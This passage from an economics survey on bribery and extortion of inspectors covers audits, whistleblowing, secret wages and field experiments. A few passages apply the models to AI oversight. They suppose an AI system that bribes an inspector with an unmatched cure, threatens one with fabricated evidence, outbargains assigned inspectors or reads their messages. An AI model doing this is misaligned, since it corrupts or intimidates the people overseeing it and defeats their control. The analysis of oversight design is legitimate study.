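Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, are less tolerant of bribery. Their inspector has to make an effort to find out whether a factory is polluting, and the hope of a bribe is one reason to make it. Raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution, presumably because an inspector with less to gain from a discovery puts less effort into looking. They nevertheless find that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate them. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the disagreement to Mookherjee and Png's assumptions,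 which put no upper limit on fines and leave out framing.

Neither analysis is very reassuring for a principal who wants no violations, however much violators would pay. A bribe can replace a fine only if the principal would accept some violations from those willing to pay for them.

Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, suggest adjusting the fines. Suppose inspectors keep all the fines they collect, so they have no reason to underreport. They will overcharge up to the point where a factory would rather appeal. If half of appeals succeed, and an appeal costs the factory 10 when it fails and nothing when it succeeds, an inspector can overcharge by 10. If the government lowers every fine by 10, each factory pays the intended amount in fines and bribes combined. The government may have to subsidize clean factories. It also has to predict the overcharge correctly and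 recover the inspectors' extra income through lower salaries or entry fees, which is difficult if the inspectors have little money.

### A commission for tax collectors in Punjab

Governments from the Roman empire to the French monarchy sold the right to collect taxes to "tax farmers", who kept some or all of what they collected. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) tested a milder version with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. Punjab divides its cities into 482 property-tax areas, each with a team of three officials who assess properties and send out bills. For up to two years, 218 randomly chosen teams received performance pay.

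One group of tax officials earned a commission of 20 to 40 percent on revenue above a benchmark taken from past years. A second group earned the same commission, adjusted for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. Senior officials set the third group's bonuses using a wider range of criteria. Many officials in these groups were able to double their salaries.

After two years, revenue was roughly 10 percent higher in areas with performance pay than in the others. It was roughly 14 percent higher where pay depended on revenue alone, and that scheme brought in more than it cost.

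But a 30 percent commission is well below the tax at stake. If an owner owes 100 in tax, the team earns 30 by reporting the full amount, so the owner must pay a bribe of at least 30 for a false assessment and can still save up to 70. Collusion breaks down only if the commission, together with both sides' risks and scruples, outweighs the tax saved. Khan and colleagues' model therefore predicts that some owners will switch to paying their full tax and the rest will pay larger bribes.

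The trial showed this pattern. Most owners in the areas with performance pay paid no more tax, but they put the going bribe for a property like theirs about 32 percent higher than owners elsewhere did, a difference of 594 rupees (about 6 US dollars) a year. They also reported more frequent bribes. The estimated increase is imprecise and relies on what owners believed others were paying, because few would answer a direct question.

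The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties. Teams with performance pay added about 74 more properties to the tax rolls than other teams, or about 3 percent of the taxable properties in an average area. More than half of these had been built before the trial began in 2011, so the officials had probably already known about them. Owners whose properties were reassessed paid much more tax and did not report the higher bribes.

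Khan and colleagues found little sign that officials were inventing tax debts. The typical property remained undertaxed, and taxpayers were no less satisfied than elsewhere. This may be because owners can check the tax, which follows a formula based on a building's size, use and location. An inspector whose findings depend on judgement would have more room to overcharge.

### Higher salaries with weak checks

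Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, and left other officials' salaries unchanged. In *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?* (2016), Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used data on the bribes that truck drivers paid on trips through West Africa and found that the police collected more after the raise, both per bribe and in total. The International Growth Centre estimates in *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?* that the police increased their effort to get bribes by 19 percent.

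If officers run almost no risk of dismissal, q is close to zero, and doubling w has almost no effect on qw. This could explain why the raise failed to reduce bribery, but not why bribery increased.

Evidence from public hospitals in Buenos Aires fits the formula better. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of a 1996 crackdown on corruption, in which they measured corruption by the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15 percent in the first months, when checks were most intense, then partly recovered as checks eased. Purchasing officers' pay made no detectable difference before the crackdown or at its height. In the later phase, officers who earned 10 percent more, relative to what they could earn elsewhere, achieved a further price cut of about 2.5 percent. Higher pay seems to have helped when there was a moderate chance of being caught. Officers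 had nothing to fear before the checks began, and the fear of losing even an ordinary salary may have been enough to deter them when checks were intense.

A laboratory experiment, *The influence of wages on public officials' corruptibility*, found that pay had a much larger effect. Participants playing low-wage officials accepted 91 percent of bribes, while those on high wages accepted 38 percent. Real officials with years of practice and colleagues who also take bribes may respond differently.

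Higher pay can also change how people try to influence an official. The American Economic Association reports a study by Pulejo and Querubín of Italian mayors, whose pay rises by 28.6 percent once a town has more than 5,000 residents. Better-paid mayors engaged in less procurement corruption but suffered more criminal attacks, which suggests that some people who could no longer bribe an official turned to threats.

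### Raising the chance of detection

A principal who finds the wage of 500 too high can instead check more closely for false reports. Ortner and Chassang note that their analysis applies equally if the principal adjusts q, the probability of detecting a false report, instead of the wage w. Doubling q from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the required wage to 250.

The savings shrink as q rises. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the wage by 167, but going from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts it by only 24. If the extra checks for each 0.1 increase cost 30, the principal should stop at 0.6. If π were ten times as large, every saving would be too, and the principal should check more.

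More checks do not always mean more detection. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent, and the share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 percent to 19 percent. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Village officials also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not investigate.

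In the factory example, q is the chance that a check produces enough proof to dismiss the inspector. An inspectee that hides its violations well lowers q. If q fell from 0.2 to 0.01, the wage needed to deter an inspector who would gain 100 from a bribe would rise from 500 to 10,000, even though the inspectee was no richer.

### Offers the principal cannot match

Suppose the inspectee can offer 10,000 and the principal can afford a wage of only 1,000. If a dismissed inspector keeps the bribe, it loses at most its wage, so even certain detection would not make it refuse. But if the principal can confiscate the bribe, as in Becker and Stigler's version, the inspector keeps the money only if it isn't caught. With wage w and detection probability q, it then refuses any bribe up to wq/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1.

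| Chance of detection | Largest bribe refused if the inspector keeps it | Largest bribe refused if the principal confiscates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 99,000 |

A principal can therefore prevent bribery by a much richer inspectee, but only if it catches at least ten out of eleven false reports and recovers the whole bribe each time. Full recovery may be hard because inspectors can spend or hide the money before anyone suspects them. A principal that can detect nearly every false report also has another source of information almost as good as the inspector, and the inspectee may try to bribe that source too.

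The principal cannot match some offers with any amount of money. An AI system might promise an inspector a cure that no hospital can provide for her daughter's fatal illness. There may be no salary for which she would give that up. The principal also cannot take back the cure once the daughter has received it, and dismissing the inspector afterwards takes away only her job. A larger budget would help against a rich inspectee, but it does little against an offer like this.

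The principal could threaten a heavier loss, such as prison, though some parents would accept that too. It could also remove the need for a secret deal by obtaining the cure openly and giving it to everyone who needs it. To do that, it must know that the cure exists and be able to make the system hand it over.

Raising q can still help if the principal discovers the deal before the inspectee delivers. A 90 percent chance of exposure a month after the treatment makes no difference to the cure, because the child has already been treated. If the same chance of exposure comes before the treatment, and the principal blocks delivery on discovering the deal, the mother has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the cure, though she might still risk her job for it.

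## What if the inspectee chooses, threatens or outbargains the inspector?

In many industries the inspectee hires its own inspector. Companies choose their accountants, and polluting factories often choose the firm that measures their emissions. An inspector who can easily lose the contract is in a weak position to bargain, but in the standard models of collusion the inspectee's bargaining power makes no difference to the principal.

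### Why a tough bargainer usually gains nothing

If Congress pays the agency 24 for proof that the monopoly is efficient, and the firm's rent is also 24, no bribe leaves both of them better off, however well either one bargains. The agency won't accept less than 24, and the firm won't pay more. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023), in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, outline the general argument that under a collusion-proof contract, no side contract benefits both parties, so it doesn't matter how they would have divided the benefit.

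With the polluting factory, by contrast, even a wage of 500 did not rule out a bribe that both the factory and the inspector would accept once the waste was in the river. Their relative bargaining power therefore determined its size.

Both examples assume that an inspector who turns down a deal can simply file its report and collect its pay. Mookherjee and Tsumagari drop this assumption and let either party commit to a report that harms the other if the other refuses the side contract. They suggest that reputation could make such threats credible in a close-knit trade, where suppliers and inspectors deal with each other repeatedly and everyone hears who kept their word.

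### How the inspector becomes a rubber stamp

Mookherjee and Tsumagari start from a set-up like that of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, in which a supplier knows its own cost and shares a clue about it with the inspector. The terms are public, so the principal cannot keep the inspector's pay secret from the supplier.

The clue is soft information, so if the principal paid for reports of a clue that the supplier's costs are low, the inspector would report one every time. The principal therefore also asks the supplier what the clue was, and fines the inspector if the two answers differ.

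The monopoly can use the fine to extort the agency. Suppose the agency's evidence about the firm is soft, and Congress pays the agency 24 for reporting that the firm is efficient but fines the agency 100 if the firm contradicts the report. The firm's payment doesn't depend on its own answer, so in the standard model it has no reason to lie. But if the firm can make a binding threat, it will demand the 24 in return for not contradicting the report. The agency gives in, and the firm recovers the rent that Congress took away.

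Mookherjee and Tsumagari limit this kind of extortion by letting the inspector claim a fixed payment whatever the supplier says, so the supplier must leave the inspector at least that much. But the payment is the same whether the inspector's clue points to a low cost or a high one. The supplier therefore pays the inspector that amount, has both of them report whatever brings in the most money, and keeps the rest. Because the inspector reports whatever suits the supplier, the principal would do just as well without an inspector.

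They prove that this happens whenever the supplier has at least as much bargaining power as the inspector. The supplier knows everything the inspector knows, so nothing prevents the deal that suits the supplier best.

An inspector with more bargaining power than the supplier finds it harder to collude, because it wants a share of the supplier's profit without knowing how large that profit is. This makes collusion less efficient, which helps the principal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari give an example, the purchase of a single item, in which the principal gains by hiring such an inspector. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that in this example the inspector's value falls as its advantage over the supplier grows. Taken literally, this means that an inspector is worthless when its power exactly equals the supplier's and most valuable when it has a slight edge. Real negotiations are unlikely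 to be that sensitive to small differences in power.

The principal can shift bargaining power by appointing the inspector. An inspectee that can choose among many competing inspectors can dictate terms, but it loses that power if it has to deal with whomever the principal sends. Mookherjee and Tsumagari expect appointment by the principal to make the two sides' bargaining power more equal, though by their own theorem equality is not enough.

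### Evidence that the inspectee cannot take away

Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun reach a more hopeful result in *Bribery vs. extortion* (2008, published in 2010). In their model, an employer wants a worker to work hard. Hard work sometimes produces high output, but shirking never does. When output is low, the employer sends an inspector, who either learns whether the worker shirked or finds nothing. The inspector can forge evidence only with the worker's help, much as a police officer can swap a drunk driver's blood sample if the driver cooperates.

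If the employer pays only for proof of hard work, the worker and the inspector will want to forge that proof whenever the inspector finds nothing. The employer could reward the inspector for admitting that it found nothing, but an inspector who has proof could then threaten to suppress it and collect the reward. To avoid both problems, the employer can pay the worker a modest wage after low output unless the inspector proves shirking.

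Suppose hard work succeeds half the time and the inspector discovers the truth 80 percent of the time. A hard worker receives the modest wage whenever output is low, which is half the time. A shirker receives it only when the inspector finds nothing, which is 20 percent of the time, so the wage encourages effort. If the inspector discovered the truth only 40 percent of the time, a shirker would receive the wage 60 percent of the time, and the employer would do better to ignore the inspector. In general, this inspector is useful if it is more likely to discover the truth than hard work is to succeed, even when the worker has all the bargaining power.

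The employer does better still if the inspector has bargaining power. The employer then pays the worker only for proof of work, and lets the worker and inspector forge that proof when the inspector finds none. If proof earns the worker 100 and the inspector takes half for helping to forge it, a worker with real proof keeps 100 and one without it keeps 50, so the bribe works like a fine. A worker with all the bargaining power would pay almost nothing for the forgery, so the employer would gain nothing by tolerating it.

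| | Mookherjee and Tsumagari | Khalil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspectee hides | Its cost | Its effort |
| The inspector's evidence | Soft | Impossible to forge without the inspectee's help |
| Who can threaten with a report | Either side, and it is bound by the threat | Only the inspector, and only if carrying out the threat pays |
| Inspector's value if the inspectee has all the power | None | Positive if the inspector is accurate enough |

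The results probably differ mainly because of what the inspector can prove and what the inspectee can threaten. When Khalil and colleagues' inspector catches a shirker, it can file the proof and collect a reward without anyone's help, so even a worker who dictates the terms has to match that reward. The worker also files no report, and so has nothing to threaten the inspector with. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's inspector can secure only a fixed sum, which is the same whatever it has seen.

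Whether the inspectee hides its cost or its effort may matter less. Henke (2015), in *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium*, studies a tax authority that does not know what type of taxpayer it faces, and also finds that the fear of extortion can make bribery worth tolerating. But his model also includes taxpayers who are unable to collude, so it does not isolate the effect of what the inspectee hides.

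### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 US dollars) per audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

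In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a system that differed from the old one in four ways.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
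| Payment | From the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent engineers to recheck some plants under the old system. Auditors in that system had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93 percent of plants, including 73 percent just below the limit. The engineers found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

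The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Their waste water became cleaner, but the estimated effect on air pollution was smaller and may have been due to chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, perhaps because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

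Mookherjee and Tsumagari cite the experiment as evidence that an inspector's bargaining power matters. It is weak evidence for this, because the experiment introduced its reforms together and cannot separate their effects. Its auditors did not have to please a client, earned nearly twice the usual fee and might be rechecked, which could each have made them more honest. Duflo and colleagues even point out that assigning auditors at a fixed price limits their power, because it stops them from extracting all that plants would pay to avoid a bad report.

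Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. But every reformed plant got it at the same time, so another change that year could explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform also depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who faced rechecks would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

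Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator introduced random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015.

### Auditors by lottery in Italy

A reform in Italy came closer to changing appointment alone. Professional auditors review Italian municipalities' budgets and advise on them, and until 2011 mayors could choose their auditors. A law passed that year replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw. It took effect in each town when the sitting auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

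Before the reform, 31 percent of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57 percent won a second term, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards all three figures were about 1 percent or lower. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent without cutting spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20 percent. Tax rates did not account for the rise, so mayors seem to have begun pursuing tax evaders they had previously left alone.

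The gains were larger where capture had been more likely, such as in towns with a local auditor or a history of corruption investigations. They were also larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second, which suggests that auditors had been lenient with mayors to keep their jobs.

However, besides changing bargaining power, the draw brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, ended reappointment and put distance between auditors and the towns they audited. In small towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to the work. Larger towns could only draw experienced auditors and still improved, so the arrival of newcomers does not fully explain the effect. A lottery may also assign someone who knows less than the person a well-meaning mayor would have picked. In another version of the abstract, Vannutelli reports that the effects increase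 with the auditor's expertise.

Mayors were unwilling to give up their old power, and in December 2019 the large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

### Silver or lead

Some inspectors face worse threats than losing a client. Colleagues may shun honest officials, companies may sue them, and criminals may attack them, as happened to better-paid mayors in Italy.

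Threats reduce the bribe an inspector will accept. In the factory example, with a wage of 500 and a one-in-five risk of exposure, the inspector will accept no bribe below 100. If the factory can also threaten a harm that the inspector would pay 80 to avoid, the inspector will accept 20. To raise the minimum bribe back to 100, the principal would have to raise the wage to 900. A threat that works costs the factory nothing, because the factory never has to carry it out.

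*Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that can both bribe and threaten public officials. When threats are easy to make, officials are easier to influence, so bribery becomes more common. Threats also lower the quality of officials, because able people have other careers open to them and find public office less attractive.

### Searching without a report

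Anonymity, the usual protection for people who report wrongdoing, does little when only one person could have known about it. If two police officers are on patrol and one takes a bribe, a report of the bribe can only have come from the other. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) ask in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* what a principal can do in such cases.

In one model, the inspectee cannot see what the inspector reported, but it can see whether the principal acts. If the principal acts only on reports, each action reveals that the inspector filed one. The principal can prevent this by sometimes acting without a report and ignoring some reports, so that the inspectee cannot tell whether the inspector reported anything.

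Suppose the principal can search a factory. A search always uncovers a discharge and costs a polluting factory 200, while polluting is still worth 100. The inspector gains 20 if a search confirms its report and loses 60 if a search shows that it covered up a discharge. The factory vows to harm the inspector after any search, and each unit of harm costs the factory 2 to inflict. (These numbers are illustrative.)

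| Factories searched after a report | Factories searched without one | Harm the factory must threaten to ensure silence | Factory's gain if it pollutes and silences the inspector | Factory's gain if it pollutes and lets the inspector report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Just over 20 | 100 | −100 |
| 100% | 30% | About 54 | About 7 | −100 |
| 60% | 30% | 100 | −20 | −20 |

If the principal searches every reported factory and no others, a modest threat from a factory silences the inspector. The principal then doesn't search the factory, so it keeps the full 100 and never has to carry out its threat.

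Searching 30 percent of the factories with clean reports makes silence less attractive to the inspector, because a search may reveal what the inspector left out. The factory now has to threaten more harm and sometimes inflict it at its own expense, which leaves polluting only slightly profitable.

Ignoring four reports in ten finally deters the factory, even though it lets some known polluters off. The factory harms the inspector after any search, so silence protects the inspector only by making a search less likely. When fewer reports lead to searches, silence offers less protection, and the factory has to threaten more harm to keep the inspector silent.

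These searches inconvenience innocent factories and cost the principal money. In the example, the principal has to search at least a quarter of the factories with clean reports. Without an inspector, it would have to search half of all factories to deter pollution, so even an inspector under threat halves the searching needed.

If no reports arrive, the principal also has to work out whether the factories are clean or the inspectors are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention eBay, where buyers and sellers feared retaliation and gave each other ratings that were 99.1 percent positive and therefore almost useless. They recommend first giving inspectors enough cover that complaints begin to arrive, and then raising both search rates in the same proportion. For example, raising them from 30 and 15 percent to 60 and 30 percent leaves the necessary threat at 100 but turns the factory's gain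 of 40 into a loss of 20.

A principal may find it hard to keep ignoring reports that it believes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the noise earlier, when the reports are collected, so that the principal never sees the true answers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this in phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Reporting of physical and sexual harassment rose to nearly four times the rate under direct questioning. The experiment measured reporting but did not test whether managers then behaved better. Workers who have been harassed may also be keener to report than a paid inspector with little at stake.

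### An inspectee whose threats are free

These protections depend on the inspectee losing something when it retaliates. If the factory could harm the inspector without any loss to itself, the principal would have to search half of all factories, the same share as if it had no inspector. An AI system that could ruin someone's reputation with fabricated evidence, at no risk to itself, would be in that position. Noise also fails if the inspectee can work out what the inspector reported, either by reading the inspector's messages or by knowing the inspector well enough to guess.

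Random assignment stops an inspectee from choosing its inspector, no matter how intelligent the inspectee is, but it does not stop a very capable system from outbargaining whichever inspector is assigned. Hard evidence offers some protection, since the inspector in Khalil and colleagues' model remains valuable even when the inspectee dictates the terms. For this to work with an AI system, the inspector must be able to file the proof before the system can interfere, and the principal must be able to offer a reward that the system cannot beat.

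## Can secret incentives stop the two from striking a deal?

A factory may fail to bribe an inspector to stay silent if it doesn't know how much the inspector would accept. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, studied parties who want to collude but start out with secrets from each other. Later economists asked whether a principal could create such secrets on purpose.

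### Wages that only the inspector knows

Ortner and Chassang propose that the principal draw each inspector's wage at random and tell only that inspector. A factory that has discharged its waste must then guess how much to offer. As before, an inspector with wage w accepts any bribe above qw, a fifth of the wage, and if the inspector refuses, the factory pays the penalty of 200.

Suppose half of the inspectors earn a premium of 500 on top of ordinary pay and the other half earn only ordinary pay. A tiny bribe works only on those without the premium, so the factory gains 100 half the time and loses 100 the other half. A bribe just over 100 works on everyone but uses up the whole gain from the discharge. The factory can't expect to profit either way, and the average premium is 250 instead of the 500 needed when the factory knows what the inspector earns.

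The principal can save even more by using many wage levels. A bribe of 50 also works on only half of the inspectors, which gives the factory an average loss of 25. That is more deterrence than the principal needs, so it can lower some of the high wages. If F(w) is the share of inspectors who earn w or less, a bribe of qw gives the factory an average of

π − k + (k − qw)F(w).

The cheapest set of wages makes this exactly zero for every bribe between 0 and π, so

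F(w) = (k − π) / (k − qw).

In the example, half of the inspectors earn nothing, two thirds earn 250 or less, and nobody earns more than 500. The average wage is

(π/q) × [1 − ((k − π)/π) × ln(k/(k − π))] = 500 × (1 − ln 2) ≈ 153.

The saving depends on how far the penalty exceeds the gain. With k fixed at 200 and q at 0.2, the average wages are as follows.

| Factory's gain π | One known wage | Two secret wages | Cheapest secret wages | Largest saving |
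|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 63 | 34 | 86% |
| 100 | 500 | 250 | 153 | 69% |
| 150 | 750 | 563 | 403 | 46% |
| 190 | 950 | 903 | 800 | 16% |
| 199 | 995 | 990 | 969 | 3% |

When the gain from polluting is only slightly less than the penalty, the factory loses little by polluting, even if the inspector refuses its bribe. It can therefore risk a low offer to every inspector, so the principal has to pay nearly all of them the full wage. This means secret wages save little when the gain is very large, unless the penalty is much larger.

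The timing of the offer also matters. If the factory can negotiate before it discharges anything, it is no worse off when the inspector refuses, because it can still treat its waste. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Online Appendix to Making Corruption Harder*, find that secret wages are still worthwhile, but the best policy allows some violations. For example, if a fifth of the inspectors earn nothing and the rest earn 400, the factory can do no better than offer a bribe close to zero. The average wage falls from 500 to 320, but one factory in five pollutes.

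### When inspectors already differ

These calculations assume that every inspector is equally willing to take bribes. Real inspectors differ in their scruples, and a factory that can't see those scruples is already unsure how large a bribe it must offer. Ortner and Chassang show that adding secret wages may then make matters worse.

To see why, take any bribe the factory might offer. Paying some inspectors less makes more of them willing to accept it, while paying others more makes some of them refuse. If stronger scruples are more common than weaker ones, all the way up to the size of the penalty, the lower pay adds more bribe-takers than the higher pay removes, so the principal does best to pay everyone the same. If weaker scruples are more common, some secret variation in pay always helps.

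Suppose the chance that an inspector's scruples are worth less than x is (x/200)², so strong scruples are more common than weak ones. If every inspector earns 250, a factory pollutes only when its gain exceeds 187.5. If the principal spends the same money on secret wages of 0 and 500, a factory pollutes when its gain exceeds about 184. Secret wages therefore make pollution slightly more likely in this example.

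A principal seldom knows how scruples are distributed. Ortner and Chassang's rule of thumb is that secret wages help if the factory's best bribe under a single wage is no more than half the penalty. They also show how to learn from inspectors' reports. A small change in the distribution of wages reduces violations if it would raise reports while factories' behaviour stayed fixed. Suppose most inspectors earn 250 and report violations on 9 percent of visits, while a few earn 100 or 400 and report violations on 4 and 10 percent respectively. If factories behaved as before, moving some inspectors from 250 to the two extremes in equal numbers would lower those inspectors' average reporting rate from 9 percent to 7, so the principal should narrow the differences in wages instead.

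Comparing total reports before and after a reform doesn't work, since a fall could mean less pollution or more bribery. The method also assumes that inspectors respond only to their own pay. If unequal wages make them resentful and more willing to take bribes, the reports will be misleading.

### Making the easy bargain a bad one

In Ortner and Chassang's scheme, a factory benefits if its inspector happens to be willing to accept a small bribe. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020), in *Sweet Lemons*, design secret payments that make the inspectee regret bribing an inspector who is easy to bribe.

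In an earlier version of the paper, Pollrich and von Negenborn (2018) give the example of a company that wants to open a branch in whichever of two places suits it better. The manager and the inspector both know which one that is, but the manager would gain 10 from the wrong one. The company asks each of them for a report and fines both heavily if they disagree. It also draws one of three pay contracts at random and shows it only to the inspector. The table gives the effect of a joint lie under each contract, before any bribe.

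| Contract | Change in the inspector's pay | Manager's total gain or loss | Bribes the inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | Anything above 0 |
| B | −11 | +32 | Anything above 11 |
| C | +11 | −12 | Any bribe, and it would even pay up to 11 to lie |

No bribe is profitable for the manager on average. If the manager offers 5, the inspector accepts under contracts A and C, and the manager ends up 5 better off under A but 17 worse off under C. The inspector accepts an offer of 12 under all three contracts, but the manager's average gain from lying is only 10.

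The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that the same logic can ruin a market for used cars. A buyer who offers an average price attracts the owners of bad cars, or "lemons", but not the owners of good ones. In the company's scheme, the inspector with contract C is the lemon, because it accepts every offer and the manager loses by dealing with it.

If both report truthfully, the inspector's payments average zero across the three contracts. Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that the principal can achieve any outcome it could if the inspector's information were public, while paying the inspector nothing on average. No contract without secrets could prevent the lie about the branch.

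The result rests on the demanding assumptions that the inspectee cares only about its average payment, not about risk, and can bear large penalties. If the inspector has no money to lose, the principal can still make the scheme work at almost no cost by paying bonuses very rarely, but the inspectee's penalty then has to grow without limit. If instead the inspectee has no money to lose, the two can swap roles, so that the inspectee learns the secret and the inspector risks the penalty. Von Negenborn and Pollrich offer no general solution for cases where neither can bear a loss.

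The proof also assumes that a bribe cannot depend on what the principal later pays. If the manager and inspector could settle the bribe after seeing the inspector's pay, they could share the gains under A and B and compensate each other under C. Honest reporting is one stable outcome of the scheme, but the proof does not rule out others in which the two collude.

### A card game against bribery

*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) studies the cheapest safeguard against bribery when the principal can pay rewards but cannot collect fines. In its example, a developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel. An auditor may find hard evidence that the hotel would damage wildlife, and the developer may bribe her to destroy it. Outbidding the developer would cost the regulator about £10.1 million each time she found such evidence.

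In the cheaper scheme, the regulator privately gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports evidence, the regulator refuses the hotel and reveals both numbers. It then pays £10.1 million to either party whose number is at least twice the other's. Each party is paid a quarter of the time and neither is paid the other half, so the regulator pays £5.05 million on average.

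Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A player with a card of 1 would win half of the time and expects £5.05 million from a report, so that player refuses the £5 million, as does anyone with a card above about 0.99. A player with a card of 0.99 then realises that the other will accept only with a card of 0.99 or less. Against such opponents, 0.99 is the best possible card, so its holder refuses too. The same reasoning applies to the next-best cards until nobody accepts.

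This version fails if the two hire a mediator, a trusted outsider who can enforce an illegal agreement. Laffont and Martimort used this mediator to represent any way of reaching a deal, from haggling to arbitration. Their later paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), deals with parties whose secrets are related.

In Stapenhurst and Clausen's example, the mediator, which they call the mafia, pays each player £1 million to take part and asks which cards they hold. If neither card would win, the auditor hides the evidence and the mediator takes the whole £10 million. If one would win, she reports the evidence and the winner keeps the prize. Nobody gains by lying about a card, because a false claim can't win a prize. The auditor and the developer each expect about £3.5 million instead of £2.5 million, and the mediator expects £3 million.

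Stapenhurst and Clausen repair the game by replacing the fixed handicap of one half with another random card, which stays face down until after the report. With cards of 0.8 and 0.6, the holder of the 0.8 wins only if the hidden card is at least 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time.

The mediator can no longer tell which pairs of cards will lose. Each player now has some chance of winning with almost any card, so each wants to claim a high one so that the mediator lets the report go ahead. The mediator must therefore pay them to be truthful. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that these payments exceed what the mediator can earn from hiding evidence, whatever deal it proposes.

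The average cost remains £5.05 million, about half of the stake, and they prove that no scheme can withstand every such deal for less than half. If only one of the two had a secret, the cost would be at least 63 percent of the stake. A version of von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme without fines would cost 75 percent. Including more potential whistleblowers lowers the cost in proportion to the number of players.

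Oddly, half of the money in the game goes to the developer, just after the regulator has refused the hotel. This can weaken the developer's reason to obey the rules. Suppose protecting the wildlife costs £2 million and lowers the chance that the auditor finds evidence from 35 to 10 percent. The developer will protect the wildlife only if it receives no more than £2.1 million on average after a report, but in the ordinary game it receives £2.525 million. The regulator can solve this by dealing the developer worse cards and the auditor better ones, which raises the total cost by about 1 percent.

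Stapenhurst and Clausen say that Ortner and Chassang's scheme has trouble when even a careful inspectee may face damaging evidence, as here. Once the evidence exists, the inspectee is always better off offering at least a small bribe, since some inspectors will take it. Secret wages work by discouraging the violation, whereas the card game also discourages the bribe.

The game also has weaknesses. A player gains very little by refusing a deal, so someone who expects many future deals might accept to build a reputation for being easy to work with. A sure bribe also appeals to players who dislike risk. The model excludes mediators who use violence, and the parties might bribe whoever deals the cards.

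### If the inspectee learns the secret

Suppose a factory can discover an inspector's wage after the discharge and before making its offer. It then pays the bribe qw or the penalty k, whichever is smaller, so the discharge earns it

π − min{k, qw}.

The factory is deterred only if the average of min{k, qw} is at least π. Since this minimum is never more than qw, the average of qw must also be at least π, so the average wage must be at least π/q. In the example, that is 500, the same as without secrecy. If the principal kept the wages that average 153, the factory would pay an average bribe of about 31 and be left with about 69.

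A factory that learns the wage before deciding whether to pollute is even harder to deter. It can pollute whenever its inspector earns less than 500, so every inspector has to earn at least that much.

Even a rough guess is useful to the factory. Suppose half of the inspectors earn 500 and half earn nothing, and the factory can tell which kind it faces 60 percent of the time. When it believes that the inspector earns nothing, it can offer almost nothing, with a 60 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 percent chance of losing 100. To remove this profit, the principal has to put 60 percent of inspectors on the high wage, which raises the average wage to 300. If the factory guesses correctly 90 percent of the time, the average rises to 450. The saving shrinks gradually as the factory guesses more accurately.

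Von Negenborn and Pollrich's scheme fails more abruptly. A manager who knows the contract offers a little over 0 under A and a little over 11 under B, and makes no deal under C. The company gets a false report two times out of three, and the manager earns slightly more on average than the 10 the lie was originally worth.

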